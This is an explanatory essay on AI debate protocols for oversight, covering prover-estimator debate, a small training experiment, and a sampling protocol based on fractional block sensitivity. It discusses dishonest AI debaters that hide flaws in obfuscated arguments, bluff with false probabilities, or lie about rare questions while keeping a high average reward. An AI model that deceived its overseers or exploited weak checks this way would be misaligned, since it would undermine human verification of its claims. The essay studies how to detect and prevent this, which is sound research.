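An objector who can't say which step is false may still be able to estimate how likely each step is to be false. These estimates are useful only if debaters have a reason to give honest ones. Scoring debaters only on wins encourages them to exaggerate, so Barnes and Christiano scored the probabilities directly.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a debater gets its best average score by stating its real probability. The logarithmic rule that Barnes and Christiano used is proper. So is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If a step is true with probability t and a debater says p, the average Brier penalty is t(1 − t) + (p − t)², which is lowest when p equals t. But the two rules penalize exaggeration very differently. In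 the earlier example, saying 99.99% when the right figure was 98% raised the average penalty by about 0.09 under the logarithmic rule, but would raise it by only 0.0004 under the Brier score.

Either rule has to compare the probabilities with a known truth, and the judge can establish the truth only at a leaf. Almost every leaf of an obfuscated argument is true, so checking one reveals little about whether the objector's probability for the main claim was right.

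Prover-estimator debate avoids this problem by letting the proposer bet against the objector's probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced it in June 2025 and revised it in July 2026.

### The objector sets the prices

The objector's task is like a bookmaker's. Its probability for a claim is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A proposer who thinks the price is too low can buy, and one who thinks it is too high can sell. The debate goes as follows:

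1. The proposer answers the question, and the objector states a probability that the claim is true. The rules draw "true" or "false" at random with that probability, and the proposer earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The proposer bets that the objector's probability for the current claim is too low or too high, or declines to bet.
3. The proposer divides the claim into subclaims. The objector gives a probability for each one, which may depend on the answers to the subclaims before it.
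4. The rules draw an answer to every subclaim using these probabilities, and an agreed procedure combines the answers into a value for the claim, 1 for true or 0 for false. A bet of "too low" pays this value minus the objector's earlier probability. A bet of "too high" pays the opposite.
5. The proposer picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. At a leaf, the judge's answer settles the last bet. A separate copy of the proposer, which hasn't seen the debate, supplies the evidence the judge looks at, so the proposer can't tailor it to the bet.

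Whatever the proposer gains, the objector loses.

Step 4 checks the objector's probabilities against each other. If the objector gives a claim a 20% probability but gives the subclaims probabilities that imply 50%, a proposer who bet "too low" gains, on average, 0.3 times the stake for that round. The judge doesn't need to know whether the claim is true.

In the classic game, the objector chooses where the debate goes next and has to end at a false leaf. Here the proposer chooses, and the objector never has to name a false step. If neither can find the flaw, the proposer has no profitable bet. The burden of proof has moved to the proposer, who must show that the objector's doubts are excessive.

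### Four subclaims, one of them false

Suppose a claim is true only if four subclaims are all true. Both debaters know that exactly one subclaim is false, but neither knows which. The objector gives the claim a 0% chance. For the subclaims, it can reuse the probabilities from the earlier factoring example, 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, each of which assumes that the previous subclaims are true. Once the draw has made one subclaim false, the objector gives the rest a 100% chance of being true. Every draw then contains exactly one false subclaim, so the main claim is always false, as the objector's 0% implies, and the proposer can't gain from the inconsistency test.

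Taken by itself, each subclaim has a 3/4 chance of being true. The proposer picks one at random and says that 3/4 is too low. It gains 1/4 if the subclaim is true and loses 3/4 if it is false, so on average it gains

3/4 × 1/4 − 1/4 × 3/4 = 0

A bet of "too high" also averages zero. The objector has named no flaw, but the proposer has gained nothing by hiding one.

If the objector instead treated the subclaims as independent, each with a 3/4 chance of being true, all four would be true in 32% of its draws. The proposer could then profit by betting that 0% was too low for the main claim.

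Suppose that all four subclaims are true and the objector bluffs with the same figures. Because the proposer knows they are true, it can pick any of them, bet "too low", and gain 1/4 every time. The table shows the proposer's average rewards if the stakes are 1/16 for the first draw, 1/4 for the bet on the main claim and 1 for the bet at the leaf. In every row, the proposer says the claim is true.

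| The claim | Objector's figures for the claim, then for each subclaim | First draw | Bet on the claim | Bet at the leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0%, then 75% (honest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | 100%, then 100% (honest) | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| True | 0%, then 75% (bluffing) | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| True | 0%, then 100% (bluffing at first) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

When the claim is true, the objector loses four times as much by bluffing as by being honest. When the claim is false, the proposer would have done better to admit that it was false, because its answer would then have matched the first draw and earned 1/16.

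These are averages, and the judge learns much less from a single debate. Three times out of four, the judge in the debate about the false claim confirms a subclaim and the proposer gains 1/4, just as when a bluffing objector attacks a true claim. The proposer's occasional losses of 3/4 cancel these gains only over many debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim that the rewards push debaters towards correct answers during training, not that the judge can tell who is right about every question. The method is therefore less suitable for deciding whether to act on one particular claim.

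### Why the later bets are worth more

A bluffing objector could try to hide a large error about the main claim in many small errors about its subclaims. How well this works depends on the argument's sensitivity, ρ. If each of the objector's probabilities for the subclaims is off by at most e, the probability they imply for the main claim is off by at most ρ × e. The rules multiply the stake by ρ at each level, so that small errors near the leaves incur the same penalty as large ones near the top.

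Suppose ρ is 4 and the debate has three levels of division. The first draw is worth 1/256, the following bets 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the bet at the leaf 1. Suppose also that the main claim is true, but the objector gives it only a 40% chance, an error of 0.6. This saves the objector 0.6/256, or about 0.0023, on the first draw. If the objector then gives accurate figures for the subclaims, the proposer wins the bet on the main claim. To avoid that, the objector must get at least one subclaim wrong by 0.6/4, or 0.15, and the proposer can pick that subclaim. The objector then has the same choice for that subclaim.

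| Where the objector's figures become accurate | Error in the figure the proposer bets on | Stake | Objector's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 0.6 | 1/64 | 0.0094 |
| Second division | 0.15 | 1/16 | 0.0094 |
| Third division | 0.0375 | 1/4 | 0.0094 |
| Never, so the judge exposes the error at a leaf | 0.0094 | 1 | 0.0094 |

The objector loses at least four times what it saved wherever it stops lying. If every stake were 1, it would save 0.6 on the first draw and could lose as little as 0.0094 at the leaf.

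Because the stakes grow, the honest proposer earns very little against an honest objector. It gets only the first reward, here 1/256, while the bet at a leaf can change its score by up to 1. With five levels in the argument instead of three, the first reward would be 1/4,096.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts, one for honest proposers and one for honest objectors. Let V be the proposer's total reward and a be the share of questions it answers correctly.

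- **Completeness:** If the proposer has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim that can come up, it can make sure that its average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the objector does and however much computing power the objector has.
- **Soundness:** For any strategy the proposer uses, some objector with limited computing power keeps the average of V down to at most a/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is an error that the objector can make smaller by computing more.

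Soundness doesn't require a stable argument. A dishonest proposer can't raise its average reward above the limit by dividing its claim in a delicate or obscure way, so the protection against false acceptances still holds. But an honest proposer loses its guarantee if its argument is unstable, which can lead to a false refusal.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use these two limits to work out how often a well-trained proposer will be right. Rewards here are measured in units of 1/ρ^(d+1), and ε is a small margin. If almost all questions have suitable arguments, an honest proposer's reward is at least 1 − 2ε. The reward of a proposer that is wrong about a share γ of the questions is at most 1 − γ + ε, once the objector has made η small enough. Training might also leave each debater slightly short of its best possible reward, which allows another 2ε. For the wrong proposer's reward to match the honest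 one's within that allowance, γ can be at most 5ε. The trained proposer is therefore right about at least 1 − 5ε of the questions, or 95% if ε is 1%.

The objector may need a great deal of computing power to achieve this. In the proof, the size of its program grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where n is the length of the question in bits, and any step of the program may run the proposer's own strategy. The exponential term comes from storing a probability for every combination of answers to the q subclaims. Four subclaims have 16 combinations, and ten have 1,024. Going from four subclaims to ten multiplies the cost by about 655,000. With 99 subclaims, the 2^(3q) term alone would be about 10⁸⁹, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments that divide into a few parts at a time.

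The accuracy required also adds to the computation. For ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 1%, η has to be 1/25,600, which makes 1/η² about 655 million. All these figures are upper limits from one proof. A trained objector that recognises patterns in the subclaims might need far less computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much is necessary.

### Figures that the proposer can't beat

In the example with four subclaims, the objector's figures of 75% were all wrong in a sense, because each subclaim was either true or false and the perfect figure for it was 100% or 0%. But the proposer could not pick out subclaims that were true more than 75% of the time. To anyone with only the proposer's abilities, answers drawn from the objector's figures looked the same as the real ones, a property computer scientists call indistinguishability.

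Formally, a test takes a subclaim, an answer and the objector's probabilities, and returns a score between −1 and 1. The probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test the proposer could run, the average score on the true answers differs by less than some small δ from the average score on answers drawn from those probabilities. A betting strategy is one such test, so the proposer can gain very little by betting when the probabilities meet this definition.

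The proof builds such an objector by correcting a poor one. Suppose the objector first gives each of the four subclaims a 50% chance. The proposer can then bet "too low" on a random one and gain 3/4 × 1/2 − 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4 on average, so the objector raises its figures to 75%. If the proposer can recognise some subclaims that are true 90% of the time, the objector raises its figures for those and lowers the others. The number of corrections is limited, and after the last one no strategy available to the proposer makes more than a tiny profit. The finished objector is a program that repeats these corrections, using the proposer's strategy to find where they apply.

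Nobody could train an objector this way, because each correction requires knowing the true answers, which might take exponential computing power to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this in their proof. They show that a good objector of reasonable size exists, but not that training will find one. Lechner and colleagues made the same complaint about the early theorems.

The objector must also know what the proposer knows. If only the proposer knows where the flaw is, it can always bet on one of the three true subclaims and gain 1/4 from a false claim. A reader raised this case in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post summarising the first version. Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that the objector should be able to look at the proposer's reasoning or the material it has seen. A stronger or very different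 proposer might make arguments that the objector couldn't defend against. Debate with probabilities therefore still needs evenly matched debaters, as the classic game did.

Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked about consistent mistakes by the judge. If people tend to rate gloomy claims as improbable, for example, the proposer could write subclaims that lead them to contradictory judgements. The objector would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that this was a big problem. A faster way of reaching people's answer doesn't help if they would still be wrong after checking the entire argument.

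### One side moves first

The objector's corrections depend on how the proposer bets. An objector that has adapted to random bets assigns every subclaim a 75% probability. If the proposer later learns that the third subclaim is usually true, it can gain by betting on it until the objector adapts again. In the theorem, the proposer therefore commits to a strategy first, and the objector responds to it. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium when the proposer has chosen its best strategy given the objector's best response.

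This is a weaker guarantee than a single strategy that works against every opponent. The protocol by Li and colleagues gives the objector such a strategy, and it works on each question separately, whereas the theorem for prover-estimator debate covers only the average over the training questions. Li and colleagues also expect training to be more stable when each side has one best strategy, since neither would have to keep adjusting to the other.

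For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the objector several times for each update to the proposer. The proposer would then train against an objector that had already learned to counter its latest tricks.

They also suggest that developers check the proposer's average reward to see whether training has worked. If the proposer can't find arguments that meet the theorem's conditions, its reward should fall below the known minimum for honesty. But a high reward is reassuring only if the objector has learned to respond well. The untrained objector that gives 50% figures would let the proposer earn 1/4 from a false claim, more than the 1/16 it would earn by being honest.

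### The mistake in the first version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the first preprint by changing the definition of a stable argument. The original definition used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of a subclaim given particular answers to the earlier ones. An argument was stable if changing every conditional probability by less than ε changed the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε, with ρ below 1, so errors would shrink as they moved up the argument.

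To see what can go wrong, suppose a conclusion holds if at least two of three subclaims are true. All three are true, but the objector gives each a 10% chance of being false, regardless of the others. That gives only a 2.8% chance that at least two are false and the conclusion fails. This error is much smaller than the 10% error in each subclaim, so the argument looks very stable.

But the objector could say that there is a 90% chance that all three subclaims are true and a 10% chance that all three are false. Each subclaim is still only 10% likely to be false, but the conclusion is now also only 10% likely to be false. The old definition left out this case because one of the objector's conditional probabilities is badly wrong. The objector says that if the first subclaim is false, the second must be false too. The proposer could win a large bet against that figure, but the bet would apply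 in only one debate in ten, so the proposer would gain on average only 10% of the stake, which is no more than the objector's error about the conclusion.

The corrected definition therefore uses marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim on its own. It allows the objector to combine them in any way, including the worst one. In this example, the worst way is to give each pair of subclaims a 5% chance of being false together. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so its chance of being false is still 10%, but the chance that the conclusion is false rises to 15%. Errors can therefore grow by a factor of ρ = 1.5.

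Under the new definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever false subclaims could overturn the conclusion. The rules allow for errors that grow at each level, and the proposer bets on the subclaim whose marginal probability is furthest from the truth. This protection reduces the honest proposer's guaranteed reward by a factor of ρ at every level, as in the example with stakes from 1/256 to 1.

### True claims that lose

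The true claims at risk are those whose arguments need a great many things to hold at once. Suppose a proposer argues that a number is prime because none of 1,024 intervals contains a factor, and knows from a primality test that every subclaim is true. A bluffing objector gives the main claim a 0% chance and each subclaim a chance of 1,023/1,024. The proposer can gain only about 0.001 by betting on a subclaim. If the stakes were the same as in the example with four subclaims, an honest objector would have lost 1/16, so bluffing would leave the objector much better off.

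To make bluffing unprofitable, the stakes would have to grow by a factor of 1,024 at each level. The honest proposer would then be guaranteed a reward of only 1/1,048,576, while the last bet could be worth almost 1. Refusing such arguments is unfair to the honest proposer, but accepting them means relying on a reward signal that would be hard to detect in training.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people are right to distrust a conclusion that depends on tiny differences in uncertain judgements. A mathematical proof is different because, although every step matters, each can be quite certain. A computer can check the whole proof if somebody writes it formally, but no computer can check the many arguments about physics, law or medicine that also have long chains of steps.

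The proposer must also know whether its subclaims are true. It might know that a conclusion is true without being able to answer the questions a person would need to ask to reach it. Barnes mentioned machine translation learned without paired texts as a possible example. A system might learn to translate well by recognising patterns that it couldn't turn into a compact argument for a particular translation.

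In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes admired the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. Barnes wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. The problem in those examples was how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and Barnes had always known that a judge could avoid accepting false claims by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The new protocol is more discriminating than that, because a proposer with a stable argument can still win. But a sound argument with many essential steps can still lose, even if both debaters would easily have recognised any false step.

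There is some evidence that no set of rules could avoid these refusals entirely. Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, consider checkers that can learn people's judgements only by asking for them. If every division has a sensitivity of at least ρ, such a checker must ask for at least (1 − 2e) × ρ^d judgements to err with probability at most e. For the argument with 1,024 essential subclaims, a checker that is right 95% of the time must ask for at least 922.

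The proof compares a true claim with a false one that looks almost the same. For a checker that requests m judgements about the true claim, the proof finds answers that would overturn the conclusion if they were different. The checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of reading any of them. If it reads ten of the 1,024 subclaims, it has at most about a 1% chance of noticing when the one it is least likely to read is false. Otherwise, it sees exactly what it would have seen if the claim were true and gives the same verdict.

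This limit applies even if an honest objector helps the judge, as long as the objector also has to ask for judgements to find out which subclaims are false. It doesn't rule out better protocols for debaters that know more. A mathematician, for example, often sees at once that a proposed lemma is wrong, without testing each step. Barnes hopes for rules that would make it possible to tell when debaters have this kind of understanding, and Li and colleagues likewise suggest using the objector's ability to solve the same problems as the proposer. Refusal is therefore unavoidable if the rules treat every subclaim as a black box, but it may be avoidable if debaters have good reasons to expect a flaw in one place rather than another.

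Proposers might also lose fewer true claims by finding sturdier arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest supporting each step with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. Suppose five sources are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. If all five relied on the same faulty data, the majority could be wrong 10% of the time. The protocol can't check whether the mistakes are independent. An argument that wrongly assumes they are may be stable and still lead to a false conclusion, so majority voting can bring back the false acceptances that the protocol otherwise prevents.

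Barnes thought that the people in the 2019 physics debates might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposed a way to find out how often such evidence is available. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge, who could not see it, would decide whether the proof relied on some other theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau found it hard to say what independent evidence would look like in that case.

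### An attempt to train the two sides

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried the protocol on language models. They trained one copy of Llama-3.2-1B, which has a billion parameters, as the proposer and another as the objector. They later repeated the experiment with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate was about whether a particular answer was correct.

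Two larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge and took a majority vote over several checks. After every batch of debates, the objector learned from its Brier scores on subclaims the judge had labelled. The proposer learned once every five batches, so the objector could adapt to it first. The proposer was rewarded for finding subclaims that the objector had misjudged and for producing decompositions that led to correct answers, and it was penalized for moving too far from the original model.

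Guan and Hou ran debates on 300 questions without training either side. The Brier scores varied widely. Some were zero, which normally means perfect predictions, but in those cases the objector had failed to give a valid probability.

Training changed little. The smallest model's Brier scores had fewer high peaks early on but never improved steadily, and the objector's accuracy stayed around 60%. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its measured distance from the original model stayed almost flat, so it had barely learned anything. With the larger models, the objector's scores still fluctuated and the proposer's reward stayed near zero. The largest model took four days to train for 120 rounds and used 200 gigabytes of GPU memory.

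A debate between the trained 3-billion-parameter models shows two of the problems. The proposer's first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The objector gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the truth, so these probabilities contained almost no information about where an error might be.

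Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute prover-estimator debate. They see a mismatch between its incentives and what models can learn through reinforcement learning, and argue that the failure is structural and not simply a matter of scale. The evidence that it is structural is thin, because all three models were small, the debates were shallow, and the judge's labels were noisy. The theorem also assumes that correct answers to the subclaims settle the main claim, which is almost impossible if the subclaims are about something else.

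The proposer hardly changed, so it can't have learned much about exploiting a weak objector, although the paper's abstract describes debaters that converged on ways to do so. The experiment also gave the objector labels for its subclaims, which nobody could provide for a real obfuscated argument, and it included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. It is therefore better evidence about the difficulty of getting training started than about whether a trained objector could resist obfuscation.

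It does show that incentives that are good in theory aren't enough. The objector can't learn from the proposer's bets until the proposer produces relevant subclaims, and the proposer can't learn from beating the objector's probabilities until those are reasonable. Guan and Hou suggest building these abilities one at a time. Developers would first make sure that the judge's labels were reliable, then collect coherent decompositions and train the objector on them before letting the two sides compete. They would wait until that worked to test deep arguments with hidden flaws, the case Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol for.

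## Can an argument lose because too much hangs on each step?

The objector has a hard task in prover-estimator debate, because it has to learn probabilities that the proposer can't profitably bet against. Its task is easier in the protocol by Li and colleagues, where it only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. If the conclusion depends too heavily on each subclaim, the proposer loses, even if nobody has found an error.

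Barnes and Christiano had a rough version of this idea in 2020. They suspected that people could trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. Such a search could work because the argument is small, or because it would take many flaws to make the conclusion wrong. Li and colleagues quantify the second condition and base the rules on it.

In the main example, an AI agent has written a social science paper and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the proposer says that 66 of them meet this standard. If most of the 99 don't, then at most 49 do, so the proposer is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An objector who picks one of the 66 at random has at least about a 26% chance of picking one the proposer is wrong about.

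In the earlier example of 50 supporting papers out of 99, one bad paper is enough to overturn the claim, and a random pick might find it only 2% of the time. The objector would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, it can instead object that the argument is too sensitive.

### The objector's two moves

Before the debate, the developers set a limit on sensitivity and choose the number of divisions, d. The debate then goes as follows:

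1. The proposer answers the question, divides the claim into subclaims and answers each of them. If the agreed rule for combining these answers doesn't give the proposer's answer to the claim, the proposer loses.
2. The objector calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the answers. If the sensitivity is over the limit, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise, the objector draws a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. The proposer has to defend its answer to that subclaim in the same way.
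4. After d divisions, the judge answers the remaining subclaim directly. The proposer wins if its answer matches the judge's.

The objector doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. It also can't get away with a false sensitivity figure, because anyone can recalculate it from the agreed rule and the proposer's own answers.

### Measuring sensitivity

Suppose that, under the agreed rule, a drug counts as safe if the manufacturer's data are genuine and at least two of three trials found no serious harm. The proposer claims that the data are genuine and that none of the trials found serious harm. The conclusion would be wrong if the data were fake, or if any two of the trials had found serious harm. Complexity theorists call each of these sets of answers a sensitive block, because reversing every answer in the set would reverse the conclusion.

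Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity. Each sensitive block gets a weight, and for any one subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it can't add up to more than 1. The sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under this limit. In the drug example, the block containing only the data can have a weight of 1. Each of the three pairs of trials can have a weight of 1/2, since each trial belongs to two pairs. The total is 2.5.

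This is a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints that are also sums. Write w_B for the weight of block B:

- maximise the sum of w_B over all sensitive blocks;
- keep every w_B at 0 or more;
- for each subclaim i, keep the sum of w_B over the blocks that contain i at 1 or less.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same best value. The dual here puts weights on the subclaims instead of the blocks. Write t_i for the weight of subclaim i:

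- minimise the sum of t_i over all subclaims;
- keep every t_i at 0 or more;
- for each sensitive block B, keep the sum of t_i over the subclaims in B at 1 or more.

In the drug example, the data get a weight of 1 and each trial gets 1/2, for a total of 2.5 again. The objector divides each weight by the total to get its probabilities, p_i = t_i / (t_1 + … + t_q), so it picks the data 40% of the time and each trial 20% of the time. It therefore has a 40% chance of picking a false subclaim if the data are fake, and the same chance if two trials found harm. Picking all four subclaims equally often would expose fake data only 25% of the time. The spot checks by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, weight all answers equally, and Li and colleagues treat their condition as a special case of this one.

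The two programs also let the debaters settle disputes about sensitivity. An objector can prove that the sensitivity is at least 2.5 by showing its weights for the blocks, and a proposer can prove that it is at most 2.5 by showing its weights for the subclaims. The agreed rule has to be fairly simple, because an arbitrary rule for combining 99 answers could have more sensitive blocks than any computer could list.

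*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates*, a 2016 paper on complexity theory, compares these measures with versions that use only whole numbers. In the drug example, one can pick at most two sensitive blocks that share no subclaim: the data, and one pair of trials. A judge would have to confirm three answers, the data and two trials, to be certain of the conclusion. The fractional measure is 2.5, between these two counts.

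In a majority vote, if the proposer says that k of the 99 papers support the claim, k − 49 of those would have to be false to overturn it. Each of the k papers gets a weight of 1/(k − 49), so the sensitivity is k/(k − 49).

| Papers said to support the claim | False ones needed to overturn it | Sensitivity (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.45 |
| 52 | 3 | 17.3 |
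| 50 | 1 | 50 |

Li and colleagues work with proportions instead of whole papers. If two thirds of the papers support the claim, errors in a sixth of all the papers would overturn it. A paper picked at random from the supporting two thirds would then contain an error with probability 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4, so ρ is 4.

Scientists who combine the results of many studies often drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this practice to their stability condition. The test would flag the argument from 50 papers but not the one from 52, which three errors would overturn.

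If a conclusion depends on n steps all being true, any one false step overturns it. Each step is then a sensitive block by itself and gets a weight of 1, so the sensitivity ρ is n, or 1,000 for a proof with 1,000 essential steps.

The opposite conclusion is much easier to defend. Suppose a proposer claims that the same proof fails because step 7 is false. If step 7 is false, the proof fails even if the proposer is wrong about the other steps, so step 7 gets all the weight and ρ is 1. But the proposer has to say which step is false, so a debater who can't locate the flaw can't make this argument and can't win just by switching roles.

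### Catching a false claim

The proof that sampling works takes only a few lines. Suppose the proposer's answer to the current claim is wrong but passes the checks. At least one of its answers to the subclaims must then be wrong, since correct answers would have given the correct conclusion. Correcting all the wrong ones would change the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block. The dual weights in that block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. The objector therefore picks a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ, and the proposer has to defend another false answer at the next level. After d divisions, the chance that the judge sees a false leaf is at least

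1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ = 1/ρ^d

If the proposer breaks a rule on the way, it loses sooner.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a false claim loses each debate with probability at least 1/64. Its chance of surviving r debates is at most (63/64)^r, which falls below 1% at 293 debates. If every division has 99 subclaims, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. Over the 293 debates, the judge looks at 293 leaves and the proposer gives about 87,000 answers. If the debaters wrote out the whole argument instead, as in doubly-efficient debate, the judge would have to check only one step, but someone would have to work through all 970,299 leaves.

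Deeper arguments need many more debates. With six divisions instead of three, catching a false claim 99% of the time takes about 19,000 debates, still far fewer than the roughly 940 billion leaves in the full argument.

An honest proposer with a stable argument never loses, because all its answers are correct. So if a proposer loses once, the judge knows that it gave a wrong answer or couldn't find a stable argument. If it wins 293 times in a row, its record is good evidence for the claim. In the earlier formula, the judge couldn't tell how strongly an objector's silence supported the claim, because it didn't know s, the chance that the objector would expose a false claim. Here the judge can calculate that s is at least 1 − (1 − 1/ρ^d)^r. This bound holds for every strategy, including changing the argument from one debate to the next.

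The weak point is the human judge, whom Li and colleagues model as a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question. If people instead misjudged 1% of leaves at random, an honest proposer would win all 293 debates only about 5% of the time. The rule that one loss defeats the proposer has the same fault as the arguments it is meant to exclude, because a single mistake in 293 judgements overturns the verdict.

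The judge could accept a claim even if it loses a few debates. With a 1% slip rate, a true claim would lose about 1% of its debates and a false one at least 2.5%. Telling those rates apart with about 99% reliability would take roughly 1,500 debates. If people consistently misjudge some kind of question, more debates won't help.

### Every question, or questions on average

Prover-estimator debate uses the same measure of stability, but its guarantee covers only an average over the training questions. Suppose a proposer answers almost everything correctly but always lies about one drug that comes up once in 1,000 questions. Its average reward would hardly change, and a guarantee that it answers 95% of questions correctly would still hold. Under the protocol by Li and colleagues, 293 debates about that drug would expose the lie with at least 99% probability. Their protocol is therefore better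 suited to deciding whether to act on one particular claim.

The objector's job is also simpler. It calculates one set of weights and uses it against every opponent, instead of adapting to each proposer.

Random sampling gives the objector a minimum chance of success that no proposer can reduce, and repeated debates can bring that chance as close to certainty as the developers are willing to pay for. Li and colleagues call honest play a dominant strategy for both sides, but random sampling doesn't always meet the strict definition, which requires doing at least as well as any other strategy against every opponent. An objector who knows which subclaim is false would win more often by picking it.

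A single debate gives the proposer only a weak incentive to be honest, because a proposer with a false claim can still win up to 63 debates out of 64. Developers might therefore need to base its reward on a batch of debates. Li and colleagues prove theorems but report no training experiments, so it is unclear how well models would learn from losses this rare.

The new rules are also harsher on fragile arguments. In prover-estimator debate, a proposer with a fragile argument for a true claim loses its guarantee, but it still earns its first reward if the objector is honest and gives the claim a high probability. Under the new rules, that proposer loses automatically.

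### Could a better protocol need fewer judgements?

As mentioned earlier, a checker that errs with a probability of at most e needs at least (1 − 2e) × ρ^d human judgements, so there is little room to improve on sampling. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and e = 1%, the minimum is 63 judgements. Sampling uses 293, less than five times as many.

The proof uses the weights on the sensitive blocks to find a false claim that looks almost the same to the checker as a true one. If we pick a block at random with probability proportional to its weight, each subclaim has at most a 1/ρ chance of being in it. So whichever subclaims the checker tends to read, it mostly misses some sensitive block. In the argument from 50 papers, each supporting paper is a block. A checker that reads ten of them has at least an 80% chance of missing the one it is least likely to read.

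In a deeper argument, the proof repeats this choice inside each subclaim of the block. Each level divides the chance that a given judgement touches the altered leaves by ρ, so after d levels the chance is 1/ρ^d.

The limit holds even though the checker sees the whole tree of subclaims from the start and can question the proposer freely. It applies to every argument whose divisions are all this sensitive, not just a few contrived ones.

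This depends on two assumptions. The first is that every leaf is a different question. If all 1,000 steps of an argument came down to the same question, a single answer would settle them all. The second, mentioned earlier, is that the checker can learn human judgements only by asking for them, so it cannot rule out any combination of answers in advance. But real questions are often related. If all 50 papers used the same dataset, a debater who knew this could show the judge that the dataset was sound or faulty, and the judge might not need to read all 50.

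Computer scientists have overcome similar limits for ordinary computations by using the details of how the computation works. Doing this for human judgement would require something like its source code, which Li and colleagues think is implausible. They hope a weaker assumption about human judgement will lead to better protocols.

### True claims that need every step

The limit on sensitivity works against true claims whose arguments are long chains. Developers could raise the limit to allow a proof with 1,000 essential steps, but they would gain nothing, because the judge would need 4,603 random picks to catch a single false step 99% of the time and could read the whole proof by checking 1,000 steps.

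A proposer might try to hide a long chain by dividing it in two, then dividing each half in two, and so on. Each division has a sensitivity of only 2, which is under a limit of 4, but after ten rounds the argument has 1,024 essential steps. The obfuscated argument in formal logic described earlier has this form. The developers therefore have to limit the depth as well. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a chain can have at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 essential steps, and it would be easier for the judge to read all 64 than to follow 293 debates. The protocol saves effort only when an argument has many more leaves than it needs, like the argument from 66 papers.

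Whether it is reasonable to refuse the other arguments depends on how reliable each judgement is. Suppose each judgement has a probability e of being wrong. The total dual weight of the wrong judgements is then at most ρ × e on average, and the conclusion can be wrong only if that total is at least 1. So the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most ρ × e, even if the errors tend to occur together.

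If people misjudge 2% of papers, this limit is about 8% for the argument from 66 papers. For the argument from 50 papers, it is 100%, which gives no protection. Even if the errors were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 judgements was wrong. Li and colleagues are right to distrust an argument like that. But if a mathematician misjudges only one step in 100,000, a proof with 1,000 essential steps has at most a 1% chance of being wrong. Rejecting that proof because its sensitivity is 1,000 would mean rejecting a very good argument.

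Setting the limit by subject would therefore make sense. To keep the risk below 5%, a judge with a 2% error rate could accept a sensitivity of up to 2.5, and one with a 0.1% error rate could accept up to 50. Formal proofs could avoid the limit, since a computer-checked proof can count as a single leaf.

In the earlier example, the judge couldn't settle 500 of the 1,000 claims. Of those 500, 200 were true and 300 were false. Suppose proposers can find stable arguments for 50 of the 200 true claims. With 293 debates per claim, the judge would accept those 50 and, on average, at most three of the false ones. If a false refusal counts as one penalty point and a false acceptance as nine, the total penalty is at most 3 × 9 + 150 = 177 points. Refusing all 500 claims would give a penalty of 200, and accepting them all would give 2,700. With 439 debates per claim, the penalty falls to about 153,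 nearly all of it from the 150 true claims that the judge still refuses.

Nobody knows how many true claims have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small enough or robust enough to check this way.

### Whether more evidence makes an argument stable

The remedy mentioned earlier is to support each step with several independent sources and take a majority vote. Suppose an argument has ten essential steps, each based on one source with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the sources are independent, at least one step is wrong 65% of the time. With five such sources per step, that falls to about 8%.

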